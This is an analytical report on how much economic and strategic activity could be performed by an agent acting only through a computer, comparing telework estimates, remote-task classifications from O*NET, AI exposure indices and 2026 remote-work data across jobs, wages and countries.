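# How much economic and strategic activity can be performed through a computer

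## What it means to perform an activity through a computer

Much of the work, trade and administration of a modern society consists of sending and receiving data. An accountant can close a company's books, a customer can pay an invoice, and a tax office can issue an assessment using only a computer. Other activities, such as laying bricks and drawing blood, require physical action. How much of a society's activity could an agent perform if it could only send and receive data?

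Economists studied related questions before AI researchers did. In 2009, Alan Blinder estimated which American jobs firms could move abroad. During the pandemic lockdowns, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Some jobs can move abroad but can't be done from home, such as running the looms in a textile mill. In 2025, Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated what would happen to the economy if software did all remote work.

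### An agent that can only send and receive data

A *digitally confined AI* is an AI system that can act only by sending and receiving data, including messages and payments to people. It may have an email account, a web browser and access to a bank account, but no hands or vehicle. The term covers such systems at any level of skill, from a clumsy chatbot with an email account to one that outperforms every human expert.

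Writers on the risks of AI usually make assumptions about a system's skill and the channel it acts through at the same time. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, imagines a system that has no human body but can do anything a person working remotely could do. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, assumes much greater skill, above that of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but nearly the same channel: text, audio, video, control of a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It seems useful to consider the channel separately from skill. People have worked, traded and governed through this channel for decades, which provides a good deal of evidence about how much can be done through it, whatever one believes about the skill of present or future AI.

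*Direct reach* is what an agent can complete with data alone, such as transferring money to a landlord. *Indirect reach* is what happens because people or networked machines respond to data. Someone who orders groceries online sends only an order and a payment, and then a warehouse worker packs the food and a driver delivers it. Amodei's list of what a powerful AI could do includes both kinds without distinguishing them. Taking actions on the internet is mostly direct, while ordering materials, giving directions to people and operating laboratory equipment are indirect.

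Trade statisticians already draw a similar line. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines digital trade in its measurement handbook as international trade that is "digitally ordered and/or digitally delivered". The handbook's chapter on delivery, *Digitally delivered trade* (2023), limits that label to transactions delivered remotely over computer networks, which would cover a software download or an architect's drawings. The test for ordering is much looser. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, defines e-commerce by how the order is placed, regardless of how the buyer pays or how the seller delivers. A sofa ordered online therefore counts as e-commerce even though people have to move it to the buyer's home. E-commerce totals don't measure what data alone can accomplish, because they include indirect reach as well as direct.

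Indirect reach also depends on the people and machines at the other end. The driver can refuse the job, the warehouse can run out of stock, and the laboratory robot may need a technician to refill it. Amodei allows for some of this, noting that the physical world's response time could limit even a very fast AI. Some activities combine direct and indirect reach. Filing for a building permit online requires only data, but obtaining the permit depends on indirect reach if an official has to read the file and decide. If the city's software issues the permit automatically, the whole transaction is within direct reach, even though the applicant's actions are the same.

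### Remote work, AI ability and leverage

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a person could do an activity remotely, that an AI can do it now, and that doing it gives leverage over others.

Whether an activity can be done remotely depends on how good the result has to be. A doctor can see a patient by video, but it is less clear that this is the same service as a clinic visit. In 2020 many people accepted it because the alternative was no appointment at all. Barnett offers a difference in standards as one plausible reason why his classification and Dingel and Neiman's do not fully agree, although both use the same American data about occupations. A lenient standard is better suited to Dingel and Neiman's question, which was what work could continue during a pandemic, than to Barnett's, which was what work AI agents operating a computer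 might soon take over.

Only tests or actual use can show whether a particular AI system can do the activity at a particular date. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals, first selected occupations that consist mainly of digital tasks, then separately measured how well models performed a sample of those tasks. Its first version left out tasks that require communication between people, access to personal information, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge, and it gave the models the full context of each task in advance. People do the excluded kinds of tasks through computers every day, so they count as remote work, but the results do not show whether AI can do them.

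*Leverage* is the ability to change what other people and institutions do or can do, which is different from a share of output. A data-entry clerk may work entirely through a computer and have almost no leverage, while a central banker who announces an interest rate by email has a great deal. Amodei doubts that controlling others requires a physical presence, since people already do so much on behalf of others they have never met. That may well be right, but it is an argument about leverage, so counting remote jobs could not confirm or refute it.

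### The choice of denominator

A statement such as "a third of the economy is digital" has no definite meaning without a unit of measurement. Researchers have used jobs, tasks, hours, wages and value added. One could also count the amount of money transferred or the number of official government decisions. Each measure gives a different share, and the differences can be large.

Jobs are the easiest unit to count because governments publish employment by occupation. But counting the jobs that a person could do *entirely* from home means treating each occupation as all or nothing. Counting tasks avoids this. Barnett prefers tasks, arguing that automation rarely makes a whole occupation obsolete at once and more often expands the set of tasks machines can do.

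Nearly all such counts for the United States start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes the working conditions and tasks of more than 900 occupations, listing the tasks in more than 19,000 short statements.

The database has limits for this purpose. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) points out that governments build such databases mainly for people who are looking for work or planning a career. The database's surveys record how often workers do a task, in seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but not how long the task takes. A five-minute task done every day therefore ranks above a task that fills every Friday, and a researcher who wants to know what share of working hours a task takes has to estimate it.

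The rule for including a task matters at least as much as the data. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) began with 18,796 task statements and kept 2,131, about 11 percent. It kept a task only if the occupation mainly involved computers, a worker could complete the task on a computer, and workers did it more than once a month. The language model GPT-4o judged the first two criteria. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) began with the same number of statements, used the same model for similar judgments, and kept 10,131, about 54 percent. The research team had noticed that GPT-4o sometimes excluded occupations, such as nursing and teaching, that other studies classify as exposed to AI. Both projects were selecting tasks to study, not estimating the digital share of work, but if their lists were used as estimates, they would differ by nearly a factor of five.

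Measuring work by wages instead of by number of jobs gives more weight to well-paid work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people can do 37 percent of jobs from home. These jobs account for 46 percent of wages because they tend to pay more.

Value added is less directly related to what people do at work. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines it as the difference between the value of what an industry produces and the cost of the inputs it uses up. The sum over all industries is gross domestic product. BEA gives the example of a kayak manufacturer that buys fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. To use invented figures, if the firm sells kayaks for $100,000 and spends $60,000 on those inputs, its value added is $40,000, which it uses to pay its employee, its taxes and its owner.

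Value added includes the owner's return as well as pay, so sectors can rank differently by value added than by wages. Real estate, rental and leasing accounts for 13.8 percent of US GDP, and professional, scientific and technical services for 8.1 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues list, for each sector, the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. The five in real estate earn about $62 billion a year in total, compared with about $741 billion for the five in professional services, which include software developers and lawyers. The comparison is rough because the list assigns each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. An agent that took over all the paperwork of American real estate would handle the affairs of a very large industry but replace a fairly small wage bill.

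Money is different because the same dollar can change hands many times. If the kayak firm's customers and suppliers all use bank transfers, $160,000 moves through computers, which is four times the firm's value added, even though people still have to mold every hull. Official decisions have no natural unit. A benefits office might settle ten thousand routine claims through an online form and one disputed claim in a hearing room. Nearly all of its decisions are digital by number, but the disputed one may govern how the office treats the next ten thousand.

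### A building manager's week

Suppose a building manager works 40 hours a week. The manager spends 14 hours emailing tenants, 8 collecting rent and keeping the accounts, and 8 drawing up and renewing contracts. The manager could do this work, 30 hours in total, from anywhere with an internet connection. The manager has to be in the building for the other 10 hours, 7 spent inspecting it and 3 letting in the plumber and other tradespeople.

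| Way of counting | Calculation | Digital share |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, if a person must be able to do the whole job from home | 0 of 1 job | 0% |
| Activities, each with equal weight | 3 of 5 activities | 60% |
| Hours | 30 of 40 hours | 75% |
| Jobs, if at least 60% of the activities must be digital | 1 of 1 job | 100% |

Every row describes the same week. Using wages does not give a single answer either, because dividing the manager's pay in proportion to hours gives 75 percent, while assigning it to the job as a whole gives either zero or 100 percent.

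The 60 percent threshold in the last row comes from Patwardhan and colleagues, who weight tasks by relevance, importance and frequency instead of counting them equally. OpenAI describes the threshold as a starting point for the first version of the test. In that study, property managers pass the threshold and appear on the list of mainly digital occupations. The zero in the first row follows from a literal reading of "entirely from home", and published studies do not necessarily reach it. Dingel and Neiman inferred which jobs can be done from home from survey responses, such as whether workers rate inspecting equipment or structures as very important, rather than going through each occupation's tasks. For property managers, inspection has a middling importance score of 52.5 out of 100.

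The real occupation is less tidy than the invented week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that property managers usually work in an office but may spend part of the day showing apartments, inspecting the grounds or meeting owners. The official task list, *Property, Real Estate, and Community Association Managers*, has 27 entries that vary widely in scope. One is to purchase supplies and equipment, while another, to "manage and oversee operations, maintenance, administration, and improvement" of properties, covers nearly the whole job. Counting every entry equally therefore gives no clear measure of hours or dollars.

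Managers also differ from one another. For *Work Tasks That Can Be Done from Home*, Adams, Boneva and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and Britain and found that the share of tasks they could do at home varied considerably within occupations as well as between them. A colleague with the same job title as the invented manager might spend 20 hours a week on site looking after an old building with bad pipes.

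The 75 percent is also an unreliable measure of how much of the job could be handed to an agent without a body, because the digital tasks can depend on the physical ones. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed tasks. A manager who has seen the damp in the stairwell during an inspection writes a better reply to the tenant who complains about it and drafts a better contract with the roofer. For some buildings, the 30 digital hours would go less well without the other ten.

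A digitally confined AI in the manager's position could still do some of the ten hours of on-site work indirectly. It could open the door for the plumber with a networked lock, or pay a neighbor to do it. It could hire a surveyor to walk through the building and send photographs. This indirect reach costs money, and it works only if the lock functions, the neighbor is at home and the surveyor looks in the right places. None of the four percentages in the table includes it.

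## Jobs and wages that can be done from home

A *teleworkable job* is one that a person could do entirely from home. In the most influential estimate, published early in the pandemic, the University of Chicago economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that 37 percent of US jobs are teleworkable. Policymakers at the time needed to know who could not earn a living under stay-at-home orders.

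### From survey answers to 37 percent

Dingel and Neiman used American workers' existing answers to two O*NET questionnaires, one about working conditions and one about the activities a job involves. The typical occupation had about 25 respondents to each question. Dingel and Neiman built 15 conditions from these answers and took each one to rule out working from home.

Seven of the conditions concern the circumstances of the work. An occupation fails if most of its workers are outdoors every day, or if the average worker uses email less than once a month, spends most of the time walking or running, or wears protective or safety equipment most of the time. It also fails if the average worker faces violent people, infection, or minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week. The other eight concern activities that workers rate as very important to the job: general physical activity,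 handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles or equipment, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, inspecting equipment or structures, and working directly with the public.

An occupation counts as fully teleworkable if it meets none of the conditions, and as impossible to do from home if it meets even one. For example, if workers in a laboratory occupation spent 35 hours a week at a screen but rated inspecting materials as very important, every job in that occupation would count as impossible to do from home.

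Dingel and Neiman then matched this list of occupations to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2018 employment and wage figures. They found that teleworkable occupations accounted for 37 percent of all workers and 46 percent of all wages.

The condition on safety equipment rules out occupations with 39 percent of jobs, the one on walking or running 29 percent, and the one on working with the public 22 percent. Most of the excluded occupations are ruled out by more than one condition. Only 14 percent of jobs are in occupations ruled out by just one, and for well over half of those jobs it is working with the public.

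Teleworkable jobs make up 37 percent of jobs and 46 percent of wages, so their average pay is about 1.24 times the average for all jobs. The other 63 percent of jobs account for 54 percent of wages, so their average pay is about 0.86 times the overall average. Teleworkable jobs therefore pay about 45 percent more than other jobs on average. Dingel and Neiman assumed that people in all occupations work the same hours, so this is a difference in hourly pay. If people in restaurants and shops work shorter weeks than people in offices, teleworkable jobs account for more than 46 percent of wages.

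The share of jobs that people could do from home varies widely by industry. It is 80 percent in professional, scientific and technical services and 76 percent in finance and insurance, but 14 percent in retail and 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. In manufacturing, it is only 22 percent, but those jobs account for 36 percent of the industry's wages, presumably because they include many of its managers and engineers.

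### How firm the upper bound is

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound on what might be feasible, because they exclude jobs only for clear obstacles to working from home and ignore many features that would merely make it difficult. They give the example of teachers. Their method counts 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as teleworkable, which looked sensible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. Reclassifying teachers would lower the national estimate by about six percentage points, to roughly 31 percent.

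The method also wrongly excludes some workers, such as travel agents, telephone operators, tax examiners and urban planners, all of whom Dingel and Neiman judged able to work from home when they classified occupations by hand. Contact with the public is a doubtful reason to exclude an occupation when the contact can take place by telephone. Occupations excluded for this reason alone hold 8.6 percent of jobs, so counting all of those jobs as teleworkable would raise the estimate from 37 percent to about 46 percent. That is surely too high, since many of these workers do have to be where their customers are. Still, although the rules were intended to give an upper bound, 37 percent is probably better read as a central estimate that could be several percentage points too high or too low.

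The first version, a white paper that From Day One's *New Study* (2020) dates to March 27, put the share of jobs that can be done from home at 34 percent, and UChicago News gave the matching share of wages as 44 percent. Less than three weeks later, the estimate for jobs was 37 percent. In the April version, Dingel and Neiman also reported a classification by hand. Each of them scored every occupation 0, 0.5 or 1 using his own judgment, and they averaged the scores. They agreed in about 85 percent of cases. This method gave 32 percent of jobs and 42 percent of wages. The difference in pay varies less than the share of jobs. These shares imply that teleworkable jobs pay about 53 percent more than other jobs in the first version and 54 percent more in the classification by hand.

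A further problem with applying the measure to a digitally confined AI is that some work that can be done from home cannot be done through a computer. Dingel and Neiman were measuring who could avoid a workplace, and their rules classify childcare workers and photographers as able to work from home. A childminder can look after children in her own house, but an AI confined to a computer could not. Email use is the only one of the 15 conditions that concerns computers, and it is very easy to meet. Only a small set of occupations is affected.

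### Asking the workers

Alipour, Falck and Schüller (2020), in *Germany's Capacities to Work from Home*, estimated that 56 percent of German jobs can be done from home. They used a 2018 survey in which 17,160 employees were asked whether they would accept an offer to work at home temporarily if their company allowed it. Employees could answer yes, no, or that it was not possible with their work. The researchers counted a job as feasible unless the worker chose the last answer.

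This test is much easier to pass. A worker who could do the paperwork at home on Fridays has no reason to answer that working from home is impossible. By this measure, 30 percent of cleaning jobs and 16 percent of driving jobs can be done from home, which makes sense only if the answers refer to a small part of the work. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot identify jobs that people could do only partly at home, so they too call their result an upper bound. Germany's mix of jobs may explain some of the gap between 56 and 37 percent, but the wording of the question probably explains more.

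A third method avoids the choice between "all" and "any" by asking for a percentage. Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues (2021) used it in *Work that can be done from home*, the later version of their survey study of American and British workers. In the spring of 2020, they asked 24,924 people what share of their tasks they could do from home, giving a waiter as an example of zero and a website designer as an example of 100 percent. The average was about 40 percent in both countries. Occupation and industry together explained only about a quarter of the variation between individuals. In office and administrative support, for instance, 16 percent of workers said they could do everything from home and another 16 percent said they could do nothing.

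| Estimate | Who judged | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman, main method | Fixed rules applied to O*NET answers | The whole job | 37% of US jobs |
| Dingel and Neiman, by hand | The two economists | The whole job, or almost | 32% of US jobs |
| Alipour and colleagues | German employees, 2018 | Any temporary work at home | 56% of German jobs |
| Adams-Prassl and colleagues | US and British workers, spring 2020 | Each worker's share of tasks | About 40% of tasks |

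The similar figures of 37 and 40 percent measure different things. Dingel and Neiman classify every computer and mathematical job as teleworkable. Workers in those jobs told Adams-Prassl and colleagues that they could do 68 percent of their tasks from home on average. Only 16 percent said they could do all of them, and no occupational group had a higher share. People may hesitate to choose the end of a scale, and some may since have found ways to do more at home, but these answers suggest that most jobs on Dingel and Neiman's list include something that the worker would rather do, or has to do, on site. Their rules exclude a job only if something prevents most of it from being done at home.

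The methods agree much better on which occupations are most suited to remote work. Adams-Prassl and colleagues found that classifications based on O*NET closely match their own averages by occupation. These estimates are therefore safer for comparing kinds of work than for quoting any one of them as the remote share of the economy.

### Poorer countries

Dingel and Neiman extended their estimate to 85 other countries by applying the American classification to each country's count of workers by occupation. The share of teleworkable jobs rises with national income. It is below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey and above 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. In countries with less than a third of US income per person, the share may be only half as large. The US share is 41 percent in this comparison because the international data group and weight occupations differently.

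Dingel and Neiman's method is weak in assuming that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. A bookkeeper in a poor country, for example, may keep paper ledgers. Fernando Saltiel instead used surveys that asked workers in ten developing economies about their own tasks, and found that between 5 and 23 percent of jobs could be done from home, depending on the country. The two methods agree to within a few points for Bolivia, Georgia and Macedonia. For Ghana, however, Saltiel's figure is about 5 percent against Dingel and Neiman's 14, and for Laos it is about 9 percent against 21. Saltiel's surveys covered only urban areas, where office work is probably more common, so their coverage is unlikely to explain the lower figures. It seems more plausible that the American classification overstates what people in some poor countries can do remotely.

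Whether farming should count as home work depends on the purpose of the count. Charles Gottlieb, Jan Grobovšek and Markus Poschke, who applied the same classification in 57 countries, pointed out that a family farm can keep running while its owners obey a stay-at-home order. Counting farm work as home work raises the share substantially in some poor economies. This is reasonable in a study of lockdowns, but it doesn't help in judging what an agent could do with data alone.

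### Remote work in 2026

Actual remote work is well below any of the estimates for rich countries. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans aged 20 to 64 worked about 26 percent of paid days from home in July 2026, based on the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey. FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026), which carries the same survey's results, shows the figure varying between 24.5 and 27.3 percent from November 2025 to March 2026.

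Among full-time employees over the year to August 2026, 12 percent worked only at home in the week the survey asked about, 26 percent split their time, and 62 percent worked only on site. Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent refers to jobs that people could do *entirely* from home, so it should be compared with the 12 percent, not with the 38 percent who worked at home at least some of the time. About a third of the apparent potential is in use, although the populations differ somewhat because the survey's figure leaves out part-time workers and the self-employed.

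If the figures for remote days (26 percent) and fully remote employees (12 percent) described the same people, fully remote employees would account for 12 of the 26 percentage points. The other 14 would come from hybrid workers, who are 26 percent of employees and would therefore spend roughly half their days at home. On this rough calculation, more than half of all remote days are worked by people who also go in to a workplace during the same week.

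These rates may be slightly too high. People answer the survey on a computer, phone or tablet, so it misses anyone who never uses one. Barrero and colleagues warn that it may also over-represent people who are most comfortable with technology, even after they adjust the sample. In 2026 people with graduate degrees worked 33 percent of their days from home, compared with 19 percent for people with no more than a high school education. Rates for all groups are well below their 2020 levels, but they have fallen slowly since about 2023.

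Germany allows a fairer comparison because both the estimate and the measurement count people who work from home even part of the time. The Local's *Is 'Home Office' here to stay in Germany?* (2024) reports that 24.1 percent of employees did so in February 2024, according to the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, and that the share had hardly changed for two years. Even with people who work from home only some of the time included, that is less than half of the 56 percent that Alipour and colleagues thought feasible. The ifo Institute's *Working from Home* describes a March survey during the pandemic in which the share was still only 31.7 percent.

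### What employers advertise

Surveys show where people work, but not whether the employer, the worker or the job itself decided it. Job advertisements help a little, because they record what employers are willing to promise. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 600 million online job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They had three human readers judge each of 10,000 short passages, then trained a small language model on those judgments to classify the rest. They counted a posting as remote if it offered at least one day a week away from the workplace.

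The share of job postings that advertise remote work rose from about 3.5 percent in 2019 to between 9 and 10 percent in mid-2026 in the United States, and from about 2 percent to nearly 17 percent in Britain. These levels are lower than in surveys of workers because many employers allow remote work without advertising it. The differences between occupations are more reliable than the levels and correlate strongly with official survey data.

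Hansen and colleagues used the postings to test Dingel and Neiman's classification. In occupations classified as teleworkable, an average of 16 percent of American postings in 2025 offered remote work, compared with 4 percent in the others. The classification is therefore informative, but the two groups overlap a great deal. The share ranged up to 38 percent among occupations classified as not teleworkable, and down to 0.05 percent among those classified as teleworkable. The most striking error is travel agents, who were classified as not teleworkable even though roughly one in three postings for them offered remote work both before and after the pandemic.

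Dingel and Neiman's rules distinguish well between the occupations where employers offer remote work least often and those where they offer it most often. When Hansen and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how often employers offered remote work, occupations classified as teleworkable made up 3.7 percent of postings in the lowest group and 95 percent in the highest. Their conclusion that such classifications explain little of the variation in remote work therefore seems slightly harsh. However, the rules are much less useful for predicting whether a given employer will let a given person work from home.

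### Teachers, doctors and managers

Three groups of workers show where the estimates go wrong. The table compares the measures for these groups and for computer occupations. The occupational groups do not match exactly between countries, and "health practitioners" includes nurses and technicians as well as doctors.

| Occupational group | Dingel and Neiman: jobs, main method | Dingel and Neiman: jobs, by hand | Alipour and colleagues: jobs, Germany | Adams-Prassl and colleagues: average share of tasks |
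|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 98% | 85% | 91% | 35% |
| Health practitioners | 5% | 6% | 40% | 25% |
| Management | 87% | 84% | 87% | 56% |
| Computing | 100% | 100% | 97% | 68% |

The rules classify teaching as work that can be done from home because teachers use email, seldom wear safety equipment and do not, on average, rate any of the listed physical activities as very important. None of the 15 conditions covers supervising small children in person. German teachers reasonably said that they could work at home, since they can mark essays and prepare lessons there. But when Adams-Prassl and colleagues asked what share of their tasks could be done from home, workers in education put it at only 35 percent, even though many were teaching remotely at the time, in spring 2020. Kindergarten teachers now have some of the lowest rates of advertised remote work of any occupation. Hansen and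 colleagues still describe the classification as correct for them because a virtual classroom is feasible, but note that schools abandoned the arrangement as soon as they could. Feasibility in that sense is not a very useful standard for judging what an agent without a body could take over. The six-point correction excludes teachers, which seems more accurate for those who teach young children but too strict for university lecturers.

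But counting whole jobs understates how much work doctors and nurses can do from home. Weekly exposure to infection is enough to exclude an occupation, so almost all health practitioners count as zero. When asked, they said they could do an average of 25 percent of their tasks from home. Their answers varied widely, with 36 percent saying they could do none and half saying 6 percent or less, so some of them evidently do a large amount of work that requires no contact with a patient. Because these occupations are well paid, omitting this work affects the wage estimate more than the job estimate. The occupations excluded by the infection condition account for 8 percent of jobs and 11 percent of wages.

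By every method that counts jobs, 84 to 87 percent of management jobs can be done from home. But managers report that they could do only 56 percent of their tasks from home, and just 9 percent say they could do everything. Employers also differ widely in how often they offer managers remote work. Hansen and colleagues compared postings for management jobs at large American aerospace manufacturers. In 2022, both Boeing and Lockheed Martin offered remote work in about half of these postings. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about 10 percent. The two firms are in the same industry and were hiring for the same broad kind of job, so the gap probably does not reflect a difference in whether the work can physically be done from home.

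### Why feasible jobs stay in the office

Part of the gap between 37 and 12 percent comes from the estimate itself, which falls to about 31 percent if teachers are excluded. Many of the remaining jobs include a few tasks that are better done on site, and one such task a week is enough to make a fully remote job hybrid. The typical teleworkable job is probably closer to those of the 26 percent of employees who split their time than to one done entirely from home.

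But employers' choices clearly account for much of it as well. Hansen and colleagues looked at 31,636 American employers with at least 100 postings in 2025 and found that 91 percent of the variation in remote offers was between firms in the same industry and 9 percent was between industries. In a separate comparison of remote offers across firms' occupations, the firm explained about 69 percent of the variation and the occupation about 24 percent. Some of this may reflect what firms announce rather than what they allow, although the postings are consistent with an independent index of firms' stated policies. Barrero and colleagues find that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees would like. The feasible share was realistic, since 35 percent of American respondents to a survey cited by Dingel and Neiman worked entirely from home in May 2020.

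Employers who call people back may have good reasons. They may have learned that new staff train faster in person or that projects stall when a team is scattered, and job postings don't show whether a employer's decision rests on such experience or on habit. Dingel and Neiman warned against converting their share of jobs that can be done from home into a share of output, because people may be more or less productive at home and because remote jobs often depend on jobs that are not remote.

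The low rate of fully remote work in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the limits of what people can do with data alone. It reflects commuting times, management philosophy and company history as well as the work itself, and these factors would not all apply equally to a digitally confined AI. An AI has no commute, but a manager who insists on having people in the room may be even less willing to rely on an agent that can never enter it. The 12 percent is more useful as a lower bound, because in about one full-time job in eight, an employer already pays someone who does not come to the workplace during a given week, though that person may come in the next.

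## Remote tasks and what AI can do of them

A *remote task* is a single work activity that a person can do with a computer and an internet connection. Counting remote tasks instead of whole jobs gives a better estimate of how much work an AI that can act only through a computer could take over, although the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers define and weight the tasks.

### A third of tasks, an eighth of occupations

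In an analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person, and checked a small random sample of the labels himself. GPT-4o labeled about 34 percent of the tasks remote. But only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three.

These figures imply that remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, the top three tasks would all be remote in about 4 percent of occupations (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34), and the top five in less than 0.5 percent. Nearly three quarters of the occupations that pass the three-task test also pass the five-task test.

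Even so, most remote tasks seem to lie outside those occupations. If every occupation had the same number of tasks, and every task in the 13 percent were remote, those occupations would account for only 13 of the 34 percentage points. The other 21 points, or about 60 percent of all remote tasks, would belong to occupations in which at least one of the five most important tasks requires someone on site. An AI that took over all remote tasks would mostly take over parts of jobs.

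The 13 percent seems to conflict with Dingel and Neiman's finding that people can do 37 percent of jobs from home. The looser standards of the pandemic probably explain part of the gap, but the methods also differ in what they assume by default. Dingel and Neiman's rules count an occupation as doable from home unless a survey answer shows a clear obstacle, while Barnett's test counts it as remote only if all five tasks qualify. An occupation with four remote tasks and one doubtful one could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

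The two figures also weight occupations differently. Barnett describes the 37 percent as a share of occupations, but Dingel and Neiman weighted each occupation by the number of people in it. Barnett's own 13 percent counts every occupation equally, whether it has a few thousand workers or several million.

Equal weighting affects the 34 percent in the same way. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, however many people work in it. In a hypothetical economy, 900,000 shop assistants can do 2 of their 20 tasks remotely, and 100,000 analysts can do 18 of their 20. Counting tasks equally gives a remote share of 20 out of 40, or 50 percent, while weighting by the number of workers gives 18 percent. The 34 percent is therefore a share of listed tasks. Treating it as a share of working time or output, as Barnett does when he estimates effects on economic growth, requires a further assumption.

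The distortion may be modest, since workers surveyed by Adams-Prassl and colleagues said that, on average, they could do about 40 percent of their tasks from home. That average gives each respondent equal weight, but it also counts work at home that needs no computer.

A more recent classification gives a considerably higher number. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models judge 17,951 O*NET tasks, first on whether each requires substantial physical interaction with the material world. About 44 percent do, which leaves 56 percent that people can perform mainly by digital means. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* kept a similar share of tasks, 54 percent, for its study.

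The choice of model explains little of the gap between 34 and 56 percent, at least among recent models. Three of them, from different companies, agreed with one another on 94 to 95 percent of the physical judgments. The wording of the question probably matters more. Supervising a team or interviewing a patient involves hardly any physical work, but someone asked whether a person can do it entirely from home might well say no. If so, many of the disputed tasks involve dealing with other people, and whether an AI can do them through a screen depends on what those people will accept.

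### What AI exposure measures

*AI exposure* measures how far AI could help with or perform an occupation's tasks, whether or not it does so in practice. The best-known version comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI. As *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, human raters and a language model judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for each of O*NET's work activities, with no loss of quality. On this test, 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half exposed.

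Exposure in this sense is much weaker than automation. If an AI helps a consultant write a report in two hours instead of four, the task is exposed, but the consultant still works for two hours and may be doing the part that the AI cannot. A task can also be exposed in a job that nobody could do from home, as when a mechanic dictates an inspection report in the workshop. The 80 percent includes everyone with just one exposed task in ten, so it is a poor measure of how much work is exposed.

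Eloundou and colleagues scored the tasks against the models of early 2023, and updating the scores has proved difficult. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of task labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. According to Lund and colleagues, the raters differed most over supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports a similar exercise in which nine models agreed much more on the ranking of occupations than on the level of exposure. It seems reasonable to trust these measures to rank occupations, such as accountants above roofers, but to distrust any claim that a given percentage of work is exposed.

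Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to measure how easily AI developers could train a model to do each task through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score. They rated each non-physical task from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as whether someone can verify the result and how easily software can simulate the setting, then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100. They gave physical tasks a zero. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero.

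Power plant and gas plant operators score low on Eloundou and colleagues' measure because they read and write little. They score high on trainability because they work from a control panel, watching readings and adjusting settings, and the outcomes are easy to check. A digitally confined AI that did this work would control turbines and valves by sending only data. The trainability index therefore captures some of the physical effects an AI could have through a computer, which text-based measures tend to miss. A high score does not mean that any AI can do the work now, or that the plant's owner would let it.

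Another approach is to look at what people use AI for. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its model Claude by the work they involve. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that studies of conversations with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot both found that use concentrates in information work. These studies can't measure what share of the country's work is done with AI, because they count conversations with one company's product. Its customers are not a representative sample of the workforce, and workers may discard the answers they get.

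Surveys cover the whole workforce but measure use more crudely. *Nine Raters, One Index* cites early 2026 surveys in which 43 percent of American workers and 36 percent of British workers said they used generative AI at work. Those figures could include people who had asked it only one question. Some researchers have combined observed conversations and theoretical exposure into one score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, cautions that such a score is not independent evidence of AI adoption, because theoretical exposure is one of its inputs.

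### The overlap between remote and exposed jobs

The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs most exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores with a measure of remote work built from job postings. Across detailed occupations, the rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both measures put occupations in the same order. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians, janitors and construction laborers are near the bottom.

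*Remote Work and AI* (Gallacher, 2024), a preliminary draft, found the same pattern using Dingel and Neiman's classification and an older exposure index based on the abilities each occupation requires. In its model, an occupation has about a 24 percent chance of being teleworkable if its exposure score is 0, near the middle of the scale, and about a 73 percent chance if its score is 1. Among equally exposed occupations, AI tends to be less likely to complement a human worker in the teleworkable ones. The overlap between exposure and telework is not very surprising, since a model that reads and writes text can help most with jobs that consist of reading and writing, which people can do almost anywhere.

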